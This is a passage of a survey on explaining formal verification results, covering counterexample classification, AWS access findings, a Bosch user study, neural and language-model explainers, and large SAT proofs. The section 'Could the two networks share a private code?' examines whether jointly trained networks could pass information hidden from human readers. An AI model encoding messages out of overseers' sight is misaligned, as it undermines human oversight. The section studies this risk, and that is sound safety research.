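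The tool describes each class with a trace constraint, which states that certain facts hold at certain steps. It can join facts with "and" but not with "or" or "not". For the crossing, three constraints would cover every collision:

- At some step, both lights are ready.
- At some step, the north light is green with a car on its road, and the east light is ready.
- At some step, the east light is green with a car on its road, and the north light is ready.

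The user supplies the vocabulary for these facts, such as "equals" and "earlier than". The tool then works as follows:

1. It asks a model checker for a violation that fits none of the classes found so far.
2. It lists every fact about that trace that the vocabulary can express, and joins them into one description.
3. It checks that every run matching the description violates the specification. If some run does not, the tool stops and reports that the vocabulary is inadequate.
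4. It uses an unsat core to find the facts that guarantee the violation, and drops the others.
5. It repeats these steps until no violation is left, then deletes any class that the others already cover.

The last search, which finds no further violation, is a coverage check like the one for access findings. In addition, every run that fits a class is a real violation, a guarantee that Amazon's findings lack.

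Vick and colleagues tested the tool on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which is supposed to let Alice and Bob communicate privately over an insecure network. The specification is that Eve, who can read all the messages, never learns the key they share. In the protocol's symmetric variant, Alice and Bob each share a secret key with a server. The other variant uses public keys. For each variant, Alloy listed up to 270,000 counterexamples before the program ran out of memory.

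The tool reduced these to two classes per variant when its vocabulary contained only "equals" and "earlier than". One class for the symmetric variant contains the runs in which Alice sends a message and Eve later knows the key. This description is correct but gives almost no information about how Eve got the key.

Vick and colleagues then added a definition of a replay attack, in which Eve resends someone else's earlier message unchanged. With this definition, the tool produced a third class containing runs with a replay attack, the known weakness of this variant. For the public-key variant, they instead defined a "man in the middle" attack, in which Eve secretly relays messages between Alice and Bob, and the tool again produced a third class that matched the known weakness.

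The two general classes already cover every run in the replay class, so a minimal list would leave that class out, even though it best shows a designer what to fix. A summary can therefore be complete and compact without explaining why the system fails.

The classes are complete only for runs up to a chosen length. For runs of up to 10 steps, the symmetric variant took about 8 seconds with the basic vocabulary and 10 seconds with replay added. For 100 steps, it took 11 minutes with the basic vocabulary and 33 minutes with replay. Vick and colleagues did not test the classes on readers, and the tool prints them as formulas rather than sentences.

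### The choice of vocabulary

A small example from the same paper shows how much the vocabulary matters. A number starts at 1 and can go up, go down or stay the same at each step. The specification requires it to remain 1.

| Vocabulary | Possible classifications |
|---|---|
| "less than 1" | none, because it cannot describe runs in which the number only rises |
| "less than 1", "greater than 1" | two classes |
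| "less than 1", "greater than 1", "not equal to 1" | the same two classes, or a single class |

The number of classes therefore depends on more than the system. If there are finitely many violations, "equals" is always enough for a complete classification, but it may need one class per trace, which is no better than the original list.

Choosing a good vocabulary requires some idea of what might go wrong. According to Vick and colleagues, nobody found the replay attack until three years after the protocol was published. A designer who had not thought of replay would have seen only the two general classes.

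Access Analyzer takes its vocabulary from the values named in the policy, so the customer doesn't have to choose one. *Automated Analysis of AWS Access Control* (Gacek 2020) gives an example where this leads to a very broad finding. A policy grants access to organisations o-123 and o-456 and to every organisation whose identifier begins with o-78. The vocabulary contains the first two organisations and "anyone", but nothing for "begins with o-78". The tool therefore reports a single finding, that everybody has access.

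This finding is sound, precise and compact by the formal definitions, but it is a wrong answer to "who has access?" Gacek presents it as sensible, and it may be a useful warning, since a customer is unlikely to know every organisation whose identifier begins with o-78. When the vocabulary is inadequate, the classification tool gives no answer, while Access Analyzer gives one that is broader than the policy. The broader answer still protects a cautious customer, but the customer can't tell from the finding that it is broader.

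### What a coverage check cannot detect

A coverage check compares a summary with a model of the system, so it can't reveal what the model or the question leaves out. Some of these omissions are deliberate. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the customer chooses an account or a whole organisation as a "zone of trust", and that the tool doesn't report sharing inside that zone as external access. If the zone is the whole organisation, giving one member account access to another's bucket produces no external access finding. AWS charges for separate findings on internal access.

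AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* lists further limits. The tool does not report access by AWS's own services, and policy changes can take up to 30 minutes to appear in the findings. When the tool can't determine whether a rule gives an outsider access, it reports a finding as a precaution.

Omissions can also arise because several policies apply to the same request. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of Ace, an identity in account 111 that wants to read a bucket in account 222:

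| Policy on the bucket | Policy on Ace | Request |
|---|---|---|
| allows account 111 | none | denied |
| none | allows Ace to read the bucket | denied |
| allows account 111 | allows Ace to read the bucket | allowed |

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time. In the last row, AWS allows Ace's request even though the bucket's policy names only the account, because the account can pass its permission on to Ace. The bucket's policy does not seem to admit Ace on its own, so an analysis that required both policies to admit Ace separately would miss this access.

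Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how AWS combines policies and compared the model with the real software on about 1,500 test cases. The two agreed every time, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model is faithful. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and the tests revealed two unusual situations that it missed. AWS has since changed the documentation, but until then even a customer who followed it carefully could have misjudged who had access.

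## Explanations in words: Bosch engineers and language models

Each finding from Amazon's Access Analyzer is short because it only has to name who has access. A failed check on a car design needs a longer explanation because the reader needs to know which requirements clash, which components they belong to and where in the trace the clash appears. Researchers at Bosch and at Humboldt University in Berlin built a tool that writes this explanation in English and tested it with Bosch engineers. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) report the results in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, which follows the protocol they published two years earlier.

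### Guarantees that do not add up

The tool explains one kind of failure. In contract-based design, engineers divide a system into components and give each one a contract, which lists what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A refinement check then determines whether the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole system. Leaving out the assumptions, the check for a system with two components is:

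(guarantee of component 1 ∧ guarantee of component 2) → guarantee of the system

Suppose an airbag system guarantees that the airbag fires after every collision. One component guarantees that it reports every collision, and the other guarantees that it fires the airbag only after a report. Both guarantees sound sensible, but together they don't ensure that the airbag ever fires, so the system's guarantee doesn't follow. A model checker would return a run in which a collision occurs and the first component reports it, but the airbag never fires.

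When a check fails, the model checker NuSMV prints the whole formula and a trace. The Bosch tool extracts the clashing guarantees, the parts of them that clash, the components they belong to, and the states and variables of the trace where the failure shows. It then inserts these into fixed sentence templates. Engineers still have to translate the original, mostly informal requirements into contracts by hand and repair the design themselves.

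The study used raw output for an airbag system and an explanation for an electronic power steering system that Bosch makes for highly automated cars. The steering has two redundant channels, a primary and a secondary. Normally one is the "master" and the other the "slave", but a channel can also be "passive".

| | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (steering) |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | One long formula that combines all the guarantees and ends `G((sen_right & sen_front) -> X exploded) & G(sen_back -> F exploded)` | A sentence stating that a guarantee of the system is inconsistent with a guarantee of its component `primary_device` |
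| How it states a guarantee | In temporal logic | In template English: "it is always the case that pd_state = Master and sd_state = Slave" |
| Where it shows in the trace | Four states with their values, none of them marked | State 3 marked as erroneous, with a sentence stating that `pd_state` is Passive there but should be Master |

The template English stays close to the logic, since "it is always the case that" is just the G operator written out. The system's guarantee requires the primary channel to be master at every step, which may be too strict, because a redundant second channel is presumably there to take over when the first one fails. The explanation only gives the value that the guarantee requires, so the engineer has to decide whether the guarantee is right.

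### What 41 engineers found difficult

Before the experiment, Kaleeswaran and colleagues surveyed 41 Bosch engineers who had at least some experience with formal methods. Twenty-one rated it "hard" to identify inconsistent formal specifications. Of the 30 who had an opinion on checking that component requirements are consistent with each other and with the system, 24 found it at least slightly hard. Automation had not removed the difficulty, since 18 engineers already used model checkers for this work and only ten relied on manual review.

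When asked whether they could imagine using formal methods if the notation were easier to understand, 23 respondents answered "definitely" and another 11 "very probably". But some thought the notation was not the main obstacle. One safety engineer wrote that "the harder part is to write correct (partial) specifications in the first place". Better explanations of failed checks help engineers write correct specifications only when a failure exposes a bad one.

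### Thirteen engineers, before and after

For the experiment, the researchers invited survey participants who knew formal methods, and 13 took part. They rated their own knowledge from novice to expert, and four had never used formal methods in industry. Each engineer watched a video about the airbag system, studied the raw output and answered questions about it. Within fifteen days, they watched a video about the explanation tool, studied the explanation for the steering system and answered the same questions.

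| Out of 13 engineers | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Selected all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Described the correct behaviour for the erroneous state | 4 | 7 |
| Thought they had understood the output | 6 | 12 |
| Agreed that it made them confident (afterwards: more confident) | 6 | 13 |

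The rise from four correct fixes to nine is the best evidence in these rows that the engineers understood the problem better, because the explanation doesn't propose a fix. It does name the components and specifications, which the engineers selected from a list, so a careful reader could copy those answers. Four of the 13 still selected only some of the specifications. The explanation also comes close to giving the reason.

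The study's design makes the size of the benefit uncertain. Kaleeswaran and colleagues had no control group because they thought it unrealistic to find 30 to 40 people with the right knowledge inside one company. Everyone also saw the raw output before the explanation, so they had already practised on the same questions. This would make the explanation look better than it is.

Other choices probably had the opposite effect. Seven of the 13 engineers rated the steering system difficult, whereas 11 did not find the airbag system difficult. However, an easy system can still contain a fault that is hard to see, so the ratings don't show that the airbag task was easier. The researchers also highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which NuSMV doesn't do. They could have separated these effects without extra participants by having half the engineers start with the explanation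 and by varying which system came with which output.

The numbers are also small, and Kaleeswaran and colleagues call the improvement significant without reporting a test. In the most favourable case, everyone who found a correct fix the first time found one again the second time, and five others found one only the second time. If the two kinds of output were equally good, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. For identifying the correct reason, there would be seven such changes, which would all go in the same direction about 2% of the time.

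The engineers' confidence rose more than their correctness. All 13 agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they really understood the inconsistencies, including the four who did not propose a correct fix. The comparison with the six who were confident before is inexact, because the first questionnaire asked whether the output made them "confident" and the second asked whether the explanation made them "more confident". A person can be more confident than before and still be unsure. The engineers also knew that the researchers had developed the tool, which may have made their answers more generous. But engineers at work don't have an answer key, so one who is more confident and still wrong may have no reason to look again.

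The engineers were less enthusiastic about using the tool in their own projects. Four were positive, five were negative and four had no opinion. Most of those who were negative blamed existing processes and software that don't fit with formal methods. Eleven of the 13 said that a list of possible fixes would be useful. Such a list could be risky, though, because some of the Brown students who chose from ready-made repairs picked a harmful one.

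Some participants also asked for better visualisation, connected to the design software they already use. Oeritte, a tool by Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues (2021), takes this approach by explaining a counterexample on the system's function block diagram, so an engineer can follow the values behind a failure from block to block.

### A template can also be wrong

The Bosch experiment tested how well engineers used correct explanations. An example in Moreira and Campos (2024), *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, shows that the correctness of template explanations depends on whoever writes the templates, even though the facts come from the trace. Their tool compares the specification with a library of patterns and fills in the sentence for the matching pattern.

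The example is a washing machine that must always either have error code 0 or be in its error state. In the branching-time logic CTL, this is AG(error = 0 ∨ state = errorState), where AG means "always, on every run". NuSMV returned a counterexample with three states:

| State | Load | Machine's state | Error code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | starting | 0 |
| 2 | overloaded | error state | 4 |
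| 3 | loaded | checking the door | not printed (still 4) |

The trace omits unchanged values. The error code of 4 is therefore missing from state 3, where it violates the requirement, and the reader has to look for it one state earlier. One of the templates solves this problem by stating that neither condition holds in state 3 and giving both values, including the error code.

Another template in the same sample library inserts a phrase that someone wrote in advance for this requirement. For this trace, the printed entries would produce the sentence that the machine is in its error state although its code is not 0. That is false, because the machine has left the error state by state 3. The requirement also allows the situation that the sentence describes. The trace and the model checker's verdict are correct. The mistake is in the library, and nothing checks the library.

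The tool is safer when it has no suitable template, because it then prints a message that it found no matching pattern, and the reader knows to go back to the trace.

### Rebuilding the certificate from the explanation

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), of J.P. Morgan's AI research group, propose an automatic check in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. They reason that if an explanation is faithful, a reader should be able to reconstruct the certificate from the explanation alone. Their system does this in three steps:

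1. A neural network turns a certificate C into an English explanation. It copies the names of states directly from the certificate and generates the words around them.
2. A second network, which sees only the explanation, rebuilds a certificate C′.
3. An ordinary program, the symbolic verifier, compares the facts in C and C′.

The certificates concern workflows for complying with financial regulations, with states such as SanctionsScreening and CollateralCheck. They include traces that violate a specification, inductive invariants and other kinds of proof. If F(C) is the set of facts in C, and the bars count the facts in a set, the two scores are:

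Soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

Completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of the rebuilt facts that are correct, and completeness is the share of the original facts that survive the round trip. Three examples from the paper show how they differ:

| Explanation | Facts in C | Facts in C′ | In both | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a path correctly and in full | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
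| Leaves out one state of a lasso | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7/7 | 7/8 |
| Puts one state in the wrong part of a failed induction proof | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

In the third example, the explanation mentions only states that occur in the certificate, so a search for invented names would find nothing wrong. The round trip reveals the error because the rebuilt certificate has a state in the wrong place. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts.

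By this standard, an explanation can be sound and still leave out something essential. For example, an inductive invariant may no longer be a proof if one of its states is missing. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise this and treat completeness as an editorial choice that the network learns to make from its training examples.

The comparison also covers only part of what an explanation conveys. In the first example, the five facts are the four positions on the path and the target state. They don't include what the path is supposed to prove. The sample explanations refer to the specification only as "the property", so a compliance officer would learn that a property holds but not what it is.

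The verdicts can mislead too. One sample begins "Verdict: YES. Bounded model checking found an 11-step violation", while in another sample "YES" means the system is safe. The second network can learn this convention during training, but a compliance officer would have to guess what "YES" means.

### Why the trained network scored 90%

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the system on 420 certificates. For comparison, they paired up four language models in all 16 possible ways, with one model writing the explanation and a separate copy or another model rebuilding the certificate. The best pair used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. (All four models now have stronger successors.)

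| Source of the explanations | Counted as sound |
|---|---|
| Trained network, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Best pair of language models | 76.1% |
| Trained network, best setting for each kind of certificate | 78.6% |
| Trained network, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| Reference explanations written from templates | 96.4% |

With a single setting, the trained network did worse than the language models. The system reached 90.0% by trying 37 settings on the harder kinds of certificate and keeping the explanation from which the second network recovered the most facts. The language models got only one attempt per certificate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the same search would work with language models, but estimate that it would take about six minutes and 74 cents per certificate, compared with a fifth of a second and almost no cost for their network. The result is therefore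 mainly evidence for making many cheap attempts and checking each one.

Some of the language models' errors would not mislead a person. In the paper's example of a failure, a model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure". The symbolic verifier requires names to match exactly, so it counted this as an invented state.

The last row of the table weakens the case for using a neural network to write the explanations. The first network learned to write from explanations generated by 48 templates. When the second network read those explanations directly, it produced a sound reconstruction for 96.4% of them, a better score than the trained system's. Rodriguez and colleagues object that templates are rigid and that someone has to write new ones for every new kind of certificate. But their training data also needed four templates for each combination of verdict and certificate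 type. When they removed the reference explanations in a later phase of training, the first network began writing text that the second could not read, and the system collapsed almost immediately.

### Could the two networks share a private code?

The two networks trained together, so the first could in principle have learned to pass information to the second in ways people would not notice. For instance, it might use "proceeds to" for one kind of path and "goes through" for another. The second network would then recover facts that the explanation never conveys to a human reader.

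To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the explanations before the second network read them. They used the best single setting, with its baseline of 61.7%:

| Change to the explanation | Still counted as sound |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| Two state names swapped | 17.1% |
| Words shuffled | 6.2% |
| All content replaced with random words | 0.0% |

These results show that the second network depends on the words and their order. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a private code, although they concede elsewhere that subtle coordination remains possible. The concession is the better reading because shuffling or replacing words would also break a code hidden in their choice or order. The test therefore can't distinguish such a code from ordinary English.

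Some of the explanations in the 17.1% may still have been true, because swapping two names within an unordered set changes nothing. Others may have become false without the second network detecting it, and the paper doesn't separate the two cases.

There is stronger evidence against an elaborate code. The second network could read the template explanations, which the first network had not written, and the first network had a vocabulary of only 543 words and symbols. But a better test would give the first network's explanations to a reader that had not trained with it. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest similar future work, such as training the second network separately on explanations written by people.

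When the same language model wrote and read the explanations, an average of 73.7% were sound, compared with 69.7% when the two models were different. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that each model has its own conventions, which other models don't always interpret correctly. People may not share those conventions either, so they might also misread some explanations.

They also describe 90.0% as a lower bound, because the second network wrongly rejects 3.6% of faithful explanations. But it would be a lower bound only if that network never passed an unfaithful explanation. Choosing the best of 37 attempts increases this concern, because an explanation that the network wrongly passes is then more likely to be selected.

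No one has formally tested the system on readers, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave a proper evaluation to future work. The people responsible for the workflows did confirm that the explanations were understandable and suitable for compliance reports.

### Language models as explainers

A general-purpose language model can explain a trace without templates or special training. In 2025, the two researchers who developed the washing-machine templates gave specifications and NuSMV counterexamples to GPT-4o and LLaVa 1.5, an open model. In one version the model wrote the explanation from scratch, and in another it improved one that the templates had produced.

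Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) summarise the results in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, a review of 34 articles. The explanations were inconsistent, and many were wrong. Simpler models did not produce adequate explanations, and local models that were powerful enough needed too much computing power. These were preliminary experiments on models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often current ones make errors. The errors are still a reason to check each explanation against the trace. Of the seven articles in the review that use language models to support model checking in ways other than generating the formal model, only this one is about explaining counterexamples.

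*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses a model checker to test language models in advance. These language models explain the choices of a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in every situation. Often a computer has learned the policy by trial and error. To explain why the policy chose one action over another, a language model needs facts such as which action was best. A model checker can calculate these facts exactly.

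One test environment is a slippery four-by-four grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. For each square s, the model checker computes V(s), the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from there. It also computes Q(s, a), the probability if the agent takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. The correct answers follow from these values:

- An action a is best if Q(s, a) is at least as high as the value for every other action.
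- A square is a dead end if V(s) = 0.
- A square is a bottleneck if every successful route passes through it. To check this, the model checker makes it impossible to leave the square and tests whether the chance of reaching the goal from the start drops to zero.

Gross and Spieker asked three open-weight language models questions of this kind in seven environments, and a program graded the answers. They chose difficult cases, such as a state with many possible actions but only one best action.

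| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Even the strongest model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.99 on a river-crossing puzzle but only 0.59 on a scheduling task. On the scheduling task, all three models scored 0.50 when asked whether a group of states contained a dead end, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. An overseer can therefore learn little from a good average about how a model handles a particular kind of problem. Gross and Spieker also warn that describing the same environment in different words can change the scores.

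Gross and Spieker argue that a language model has to pass such tests before anyone can trust its explanations. This is reasonable when the model has to work out the facts itself, but a tool could give it the values the model checker computed. With a counterexample, many of the relevant facts are already in the trace. Passing the tests isn't enough either, because a model that knows the best action can still give a bad reason for it. The program graded short structured answers, and they did not test free-text explanations or human readers.

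### Testing the reader and the explanation together

Kaleeswaran and colleagues measured understanding by asking what engineers could do after reading an explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues measured faithfulness by checking whether the facts in an explanation match the certificate. Good results on one measure don't imply good results on the other. An explanation can include every state of a certificate and still leave a compliance officer unable to say what has been proved. A false explanation can also be easy to follow, as the sentence about the washing machine would be for anyone who hadn't read the trace.

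A single experiment could measure both by replacing the second network with a person. The participant would read only the explanation and then write down which states occurred, in what order, and what they proved. If the symbolic verifier found a mistake, the researchers could compare the participant's answer with the text to see whether the explanation was wrong or the participant had misread it.

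Researchers could also plant errors in some of the explanations and count how many readers still accept them. This would test more directly whether readers' confidence depends on the explanation being correct. The Bosch experiment could not test this because everyone in it received a correct explanation.

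## SAT proofs too long to read: the Pythagorean triples problem

The certificates in the J.P. Morgan study were short, so a reader who doubted an explanation could look at the original. Some SAT certificates are far too long for that. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) answered an open question in mathematics with a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

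### Colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Making the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue doesn't work, because 6, 8 and 10 form a triple and are all even. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer, and the best colouring anyone had found covered the numbers up to 7,664.

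Heule and colleagues proved that a suitable colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825, so the answer to the original question is no. A computer can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second. The proof for 7,825 has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

The translation into a formula is simple. The variable xᵢ is true if the number i is red and false if it is blue. Each triple contributes two clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

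(x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅)

The first clause requires at least one red number and the second at least one blue one. Up to 7,825 there are 9,472 triples.

Two simplifications made the formula easier to solve. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can colour it last and give it whichever colour the triple needs, so the solver can ignore that triple. Removing such triples repeatedly left 7,336. Heule and colleagues also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often. Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another one, so if there is a solution, there is one in which 2,520 is red.

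### A million cases

Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, illustrate the search with a smaller problem. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 so that no sum a + b = c of three different numbers has a single colour. There are 512 colourings, but a solver needs to consider only six cases. In one of them, 1 and 3 are blue:

- 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3.
- 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4.
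- 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6.
- 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9.
- But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are now red.

These few lines rule out 128 colourings at once. The Pythagorean proof uses the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. One program split the problem into exactly a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. It chose which number to split on next by trying out colours and measuring how much each choice would simplify the formula. Heule and colleagues adjusted this measure by hand, which cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 to 35,000 hours. The program then split every case again, giving billions of smaller cases that a second solver refuted.

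| | Computing time or size |
|---|---|
| Splitting | 21,900 processor hours |
| Solving | 13,200 processor hours |
| Checking the proof | about 16,000 processor hours |
| Full proof | almost 200 terabytes |
| Full proof after compression | 14 terabytes |
| List of cases that Heule and colleagues published | 68 gigabytes |

Solving the problem took about two days on 800 processors working in parallel. The published file contains only the cases, without the reasoning that refutes them, so anyone who wants to check the result has to regenerate the proof first. This takes about 13,000 processor hours, but Heule and colleagues considered it easier than downloading and unpacking 14 terabytes.

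A proof by cases also has to show that no case is missing. Heule and colleagues gave a solver a formula stating that a colouring fits none of the million cases, and the solver proved that no such colouring exists. Amazon's access findings passed the same kind of check.

### How a program checks the proof

Solvers write their proofs as lists of clauses. Take a formula with four clauses:

```
1.  a or b
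2.  not a or b
3.  a or not b
4.  not a or not b
```

The checker relies on unit propagation. If every alternative in a clause except one is false, the remaining one must be true. To test a new clause, the checker supposes that it is false and propagates until some clause has no alternative left. The proof for this formula has two steps:

- **Step 5: b.** Suppose b is false. Clause 1 then makes a true, which leaves clause 2 with no true alternative. So b must be true.
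- **Step 6: the empty clause.** Since b is true, clause 3 makes a true, and clause 4 then fails. This time the checker hasn't supposed anything, so the formula itself is contradictory.

The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can make it true. A proof that reaches it shows that the formula has no solution.

Heule and colleagues used a format called DRAT, which adds two kinds of step. One deletes a clause that the proof no longer needs, which speeds up propagation. The other adds a clause that doesn't follow from the formula but can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. Heule and Kullmann give the example (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y), which is true whenever x is true. Adding (¬x ∨ y) rules out the solution in which y is false, but switching y to true in that solution gives one that satisfies the new clause too.

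The checker can confirm this without the solutions. For a new clause C and one of its alternatives, here y, it takes each existing clause D that contains the opposite, ¬y, and assumes that C and the rest of D are all false. Propagation must then produce a contradiction. In the example, C is false only if x is true, but the rest of D is false only if x is false. DRAT can also express the decision to make 2,520 red, which doesn't follow from the triples either.

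Solvers learn many clauses that turn out to be useless. In the small example, a solver might also have derived the clause a from clauses 1 and 3. A trimming program starts at the empty clause and works backward, keeping only the clauses that some later step uses. Step 6 uses clauses 3, 4 and 5, and step 5 uses clauses 1 and 2, so the trimmer drops the extra clause.

A trimmer can also record, in order, which clauses each step uses. The LRAT format stores these hints, so step 6 becomes "empty clause, using 5, 3, 4". Philipp (2026) explains in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a checker for this format doesn't have to search, which makes the checker small enough to verify.

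A formally verified checker comes with a proof that whenever it accepts, the formula it read has no solution. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, wrote one in the proof assistant Coq and applied it to the Pythagorean problem. They regenerated the 175-terabyte proof and added hints with a version of the trimmer drat-trim, which increased its size to 389 terabytes. Their checker accepted all million cases after 2,608 days of processor time and never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

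As with other certificates, mistakes in the solver or the trimmer then don't endanger the result. Philipp reports finding errors in five solvers and three proof checkers, including drat-trim, that can make them accept false claims.

Even a verified checker depends on unverified parts, such as the compiler and the code that prints the verdict. AI agents wrote Philipp's checkers and the proofs that they are correct. In one test, a checker deliberately altered to print "verified" for every proof it rejected still passed verification, because the correctness theorem didn't yet cover the choice of message. Philipp then extended the theorem to cover it.

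### An empty hexagon among 30 points

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that their result settles the mathematical question only if the formula states that question correctly. For Pythagorean triples, it is easy to accept that the formula is correct, since the program that writes it has 19 lines. For other problems, most of the mathematics is in translating the question into a formula.

Heule and Scheucher proved in 2024 that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Mathematicians already knew that 29 points are not always enough. The proof took 17,300 processor hours, but the formula is harder to trust than the computation, because it has to describe points with infinitely many possible coordinates using only the true-or-false variables a SAT solver can handle.

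*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) explains the translation. For any three points p, q and r, the path from p through q to r turns either left or right. These turns alone determine whether a set of points contains an empty hexagon, so the formula needs one variable per turn and no coordinates. But a direct encoding is too slow to solve, so Heule and Scheucher assumed that the points are in a convenient order and position, and tested four triangles that cover a hexagon instead of all 20 triangles between its corners. If any of these shortcuts were wrong, the formula could be unsolvable even though a set of 30 points without an empty hexagon existed.

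Heule and Scheucher had only sketched the argument for the shortcuts. Subercaseaux and colleagues, a group that includes Heule, proved it in Lean, which took about 300 hours of work and 4,700 lines of code. They found a small error and a misprint, neither of which invalidated the theorem. The error was in a step that assumed x/y increases from point to point, when only y/x does. The misprint was in one condition, although the original program used the correct condition.

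Subercaseaux and colleagues ran the solver again on the formula that Lean produced, split into 312,418 parts, and a verified checker called cake_lpr checked the proofs as the solver produced them. The proofs would have filled hundreds of terabytes and were never loaded into Lean, which takes the formula's unsolvability as an axiom. This leaves one gap, because readers have to trust that cake_lpr worked on the same formula.

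### Explaining a solution step by step

The Pythagorean computation produced one short explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825. Heule and colleagues found that once 2,520 is red, each of 2,304 numbers has the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625² + 7,800² is also 7,825², so it would have to be red as well.

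Anyone with a calculator can check this, and it shows why the colouring fails at 7,825. But only the computation establishes that the colours of those four numbers are forced.

For smaller problems, researchers have tried to make the whole argument readable. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) works with logic grid puzzles. In its main example, the reader has to work out from a list of clues which person ate which pasta, with which sauce and at what price. Two kinds of built-in rule also apply: each person has exactly one sauce, and if Angie had arrabiata and the arrabiata came with farfalle, then Angie had farfalle.

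Each step of an explanation derives new facts from known facts and a few constraints, where a constraint is a clue or a built-in rule. To explain a fact, the program adds its opposite to everything known, which creates a contradiction, and extracts a minimal unsat core. Apart from the added opposite, whatever is in the core explains the fact. There are usually many possible steps, so the program looks for one with a low cost:

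cost = base cost + number of known facts + 5 × number of constraints

The base cost is 0 for a single built-in rule, 100 for several built-in rules without a clue, and 100 for each clue. For example, the step from "the arrabiata came with farfalle" to "it didn't come with any other pasta" uses one fact and one rule, so it costs 6. Any step with a clue costs more than 100, so the program first derives all the easy consequences of the facts it already has.

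Some steps are hard even at the lowest cost. One clue states that whoever ordered rotini paid $8 more or $8 less than Damon. Together with three known facts, this implies that farfalle doesn't cost $8. The program explains the step with a nested argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose farfalle costs $8. Damon didn't eat farfalle, so he didn't pay $8.
2. Farfalle then doesn't cost $16, and neither do the other two pastas, so rotini does.
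3. By the clue, Damon must have paid $8, which contradicts the first step.

Bogaerts and colleagues tested the program on nine puzzles from a book and on the pasta puzzle, which someone had sent them after getting stuck. The explanations had between 83 and 122 steps. Only 15% to 23% of the steps used a clue, and none needed two clues at once. The program found a nested argument for every step that combined a clue with built-in rules, but it took between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle. Bogaerts and colleagues also chose the costs from their own observations and didn't test the explanations on readers.

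Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, learned the penalties from people instead. They give two explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. One uses four known digits and three constraints, and the other uses eight digits and one constraint. The first is smaller, but they consider the second easier to follow because the reader has to think about only one row, column or block. The second would also score better under the 2020 formula, which penalizes constraints more than facts.

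Thirty participants compared pairs of explanations, and after each choice the program adjusted the weight it gave each feature, such as the number of row constraints. After 10 comparisons, participants preferred the smallest explanations to those based on the learned weights, by 52% to 25%. After 30 comparisons, they preferred the learned explanations, by 71% to 11%. This is good evidence that the smallest explanation is often not the one readers like best. It doesn't show that participants understood the learned explanations better, because nobody asked them to find an error or continue the reasoning.

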